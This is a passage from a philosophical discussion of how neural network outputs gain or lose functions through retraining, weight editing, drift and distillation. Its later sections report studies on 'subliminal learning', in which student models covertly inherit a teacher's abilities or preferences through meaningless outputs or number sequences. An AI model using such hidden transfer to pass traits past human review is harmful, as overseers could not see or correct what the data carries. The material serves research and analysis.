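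Two networks with a shared training history can perform equally well on familiar kinds of data but differently on a new kind. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten networks from one pretrained network to detect an eye disease that diabetes can cause. For the four types of camera in the training data, two of the networks gave probabilities that were about equally trustworthy. For a fifth type, which was not in the training data, one network's probabilities were much less trustworthy than the other's. If both outputs mean that the patient has the disease, at least one network gives misleading probabilities with the new camera. A clinic that had tested the networks only on the first four types would have had no reason to prefer either.

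### Retraining and the loss of old functions

A company can also retrain a network's existing output states for another task. For example, the surveyor who has been using the old cow network to find pasture might retrain it with her own targets. When does its "cow" state stop being supposed to find cows?

Suppose her network is a unit with a weight of 1.8 for a cow's shape and 0.4 for grass. Half of her photographs show a cow on a road, with the target 0, and half show empty pasture, with the target 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step lowers the shape weight to about 1.76 and raises the grass weight to 0.42. The grass weight exceeds the shape weight after 25 steps. The unit stops going into its old "cow" state for a cow on a road only after 53 steps.

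One answer is that the function changes as soon as the surveyor starts retraining the network. When a chameleon moves from a carpet to grass, its pigment mechanism is at once supposed to produce green, even while its skin is still red and blue. Likewise, the training algorithm is supposed to fit the surveyor's data from the first step. This explains why she can call the unit's early answers mistakes that training then corrects. But after one step, the old training still explains nearly everything about the weights, so on an account like Shea's, where stabilisation comes in degrees, the new function would gradually replace the old one.

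The same question arises for organs whose use has changed, such as penguin flippers. In 1994 the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed a modern history view, on which a trait's functions are the effects that explain why selection has recently kept it. Recent selection kept flippers because they helped penguins swim, so swimming is their function now.

The view favours pasture as the meaning of the surveyor's unit once her training explains why the weights are as they are. It is harder to apply to a network whose weights no longer change. For such a network, it seems more sensible to count "recent" back from the last event that shaped or preserved the weights, such as a training step or a decision to keep the network because it worked. An untouched file then keeps its old function, and so do the thousand copies on the farm cameras, whatever the surveyor does to hers. Similarly, the birds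 that still fly kept wings for flying when the ancestors of penguins took to the water. If "recent" instead meant the last few years, an unused copy of the cow classifier would lose its function simply by staying on a disk. An unused organ tends to degenerate because selection no longer removes harmful mutations, but an unused file stays the same.

Retraining can also add a function without removing one. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that fine-tuning gives some of a language model's internal states functions that concern the world. Those states may still help the model predict text. If the surveyor had mixed her photographs with the company's and given each job its own output, the hidden features that served both jobs would have had two functions.

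### Changes without new targets

A network can be changed without training. Cappelen and Dever describe a network that recognises Pacific black ducks. Its owners want one that recognises eider ducks. Instead of collecting new photographs, they give a second program the old weights and a description of an eider's typical colouring. The program works out new weights, and the resulting network usually recognises eiders. Are its reports about eiders?

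The new network inherits much of its structure from the old one, but no earlier network in its family succeeded by finding eiders, and training never corrected it for missing them. It therefore has no direct proper function of finding eiders, and no such function from feedback. It could still have a derived function of finding them. If people use the second program because it turns recognisers of one kind of bird into recognisers of another, then the program is supposed to produce an eider recogniser when given a description of eiders. If the program is entirely new, the function has to come from its makers' intentions, as with a new kind of can opener.

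Male eiders are mostly black and white for much of the year and females are brown, so if the description covered only the males' colouring, the network would miss most females. Those misses are errors if the state means "eider", but not if it means "duck with this colouring". The second program fitted the network to the colouring, while its users wanted eiders, so this case depends on people's intentions far more than an ordinary classifier does.

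The cancer detector that keeps adjusting itself after training is a harder example. It looks for patterns in new cases without new targets, and its answers gradually move away from the original ones. Cappelen and Dever describe three versions. In one, the detector becomes better than doctors at finding cancer. In another, "cancer" turns out to be a confused category, and the detector has settled on a medically sounder one. In the third, it has drifted to a random and useless feature of blood chemistry. We can't distinguish these versions by the detector's adjustments alone, since in all of them the program simply follows patterns in its data.

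History and use together can distinguish these cases. The useless drift has helped nobody, so the output has gained no new function and is failing at its old one, which is to indicate cancer. The detector that outperforms the doctors has kept its function and performs it better. In the case of the sounder category, an output that departs from the original category is at first a false report about cancer. But if doctors go on acting on the outputs, and their patients recover because the treatment suits the new category, those successes explain why the clinic keeps the detector. On the modern history view, the output then comes to mean the new category.

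No particular patient's recovery marks the moment of change. Cappelen and Dever think many such questions have no answer yet and will depend on decisions speakers make as they get used to these systems. That is plausible for the middle of a gradual change, where Millikan also expects few sharp boundaries, but much less plausible for the useless drift. A hospital couldn't make those outputs correct by deciding to call the blood feature "cancer", because patients who needed treatment for cancer would still go without it.

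### A student and its teacher

In distillation, engineers train one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. They usually do this to get a network that has the same abilities but needs less computation to run. If the teacher labels horses at dusk "cow", the student is trained to do the same. Judged by that training alone, the student's label is correct. But people use distillation to pass on useful abilities, and the teacher was useful because it identified cows, so on the derived-function account both networks mislabel the horses.

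That reasoning assumes that the student learns from the teacher's class outputs. But in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues gave a teacher ten outputs for the ten handwritten digits, plus three extra outputs that stood for nothing, and trained only the digit outputs. They then trained a student to match only the three extra outputs. According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), the student classified more than half of a set of test digits correctly, when guessing would get about 10%.

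For example, suppose a hidden unit has activity ax for an input x, and feeds a class score vax and an extra output uax. The teacher and student both start with a, v and u equal to 1, and for simplicity v and u stay fixed. Training on cows raises the teacher's a to 1.2, so its extra output for an input of 1 rises from 1 to 1.2. To match that output, the student must also raise its a to 1.2, which raises its own class score. Its probability for "cow" goes from 0.73 to 0.77, although nobody has shown it a cow or corrected its class output.

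A student that starts with a = −1, v = 1 and u = −1 also has an extra output of 1 at first, and that output can reach 1.2 only if a falls to −1.2. The student then matches the teacher's extra output equally well, but its probability for "cow" drops from 0.27 to 0.23 instead of rising.

Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, repeated the digit experiment with several controls. Their students saw only random noise, never a picture of a digit:

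| How the student learned | Accuracy on digits |
|---|---|
| From the teacher's starting weights | 75.2% |
| From different starting weights | 9.5% |
| From the same starting weights, changing only the hidden layer | 73.1% |
| From the same starting weights, changing only the weights to the extra outputs | 8.4% |
| No training | 8.4% |

The ability therefore passed through the hidden layer. The student still classified most of the digits correctly even when the weights from that layer to the ten class outputs stayed at their random starting values.

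The student's own training doesn't seem to give its class outputs a function. By the standard of that training, the student's skill with digits is a side effect. The training never scored the class outputs, and Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, found good evidence that reading digits contributed nothing to matching the extra outputs, which it did score. Their students averaged 55% on digits over 100 runs. When the researchers removed from each update the part that would also have improved digit reading, accuracy fell to about 10%, but the students matched the extra outputs as well as before.

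A student network may share the meanings of its teacher's labels because it copies the teacher. If the teacher had learned from targets with 3 and 8 exchanged, a student with the same starting weights as the teacher would presumably have exchanged them too, so the student's hidden layer seems to be a rough copy of the teacher's in this respect. But Millikan's definition also requires the ancestors' success to explain why the copy exists. If a company distilled the teacher because it read digits well, the student's class outputs would inherit the function of indicating digits. If researchers made the same student only as an experiment, the teacher's success with digits would explain much less about why the student exists. Two identical students could therefore differ in function because people made them for different reasons. Once somebody uses either student to sort letters by postcode, its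 outputs also have a function that comes from that use, whatever the reason the student was made.

Language models can transfer traits in this way even without common starting weights, though the effect is much weaker. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, gave teachers a preference for some animal and trained students on number sequences the teachers wrote. They counted how many students came to favour the animal more than any comparison student whose teacher had no such preference. In one family of models, 97% did so when teacher and student came from the same pretrained model, with a median gain of 35 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and were trained on their texts in a different order, 19% did so, with a median gain of 0.8 points. Some transfer also occurred between models of different designs.

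Part of the effect may simply come from how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues replaced the teachers' numbers with random ones that matched them in frequency, and between 40% and 92% of the effect remained in the same family of models. The frequencies carried information about the teacher's preference, although nobody had put it there for a student to use. On a proper-function theory, they are therefore natural signs of the preference, as smoke is a sign of fire, rather than messages about it.
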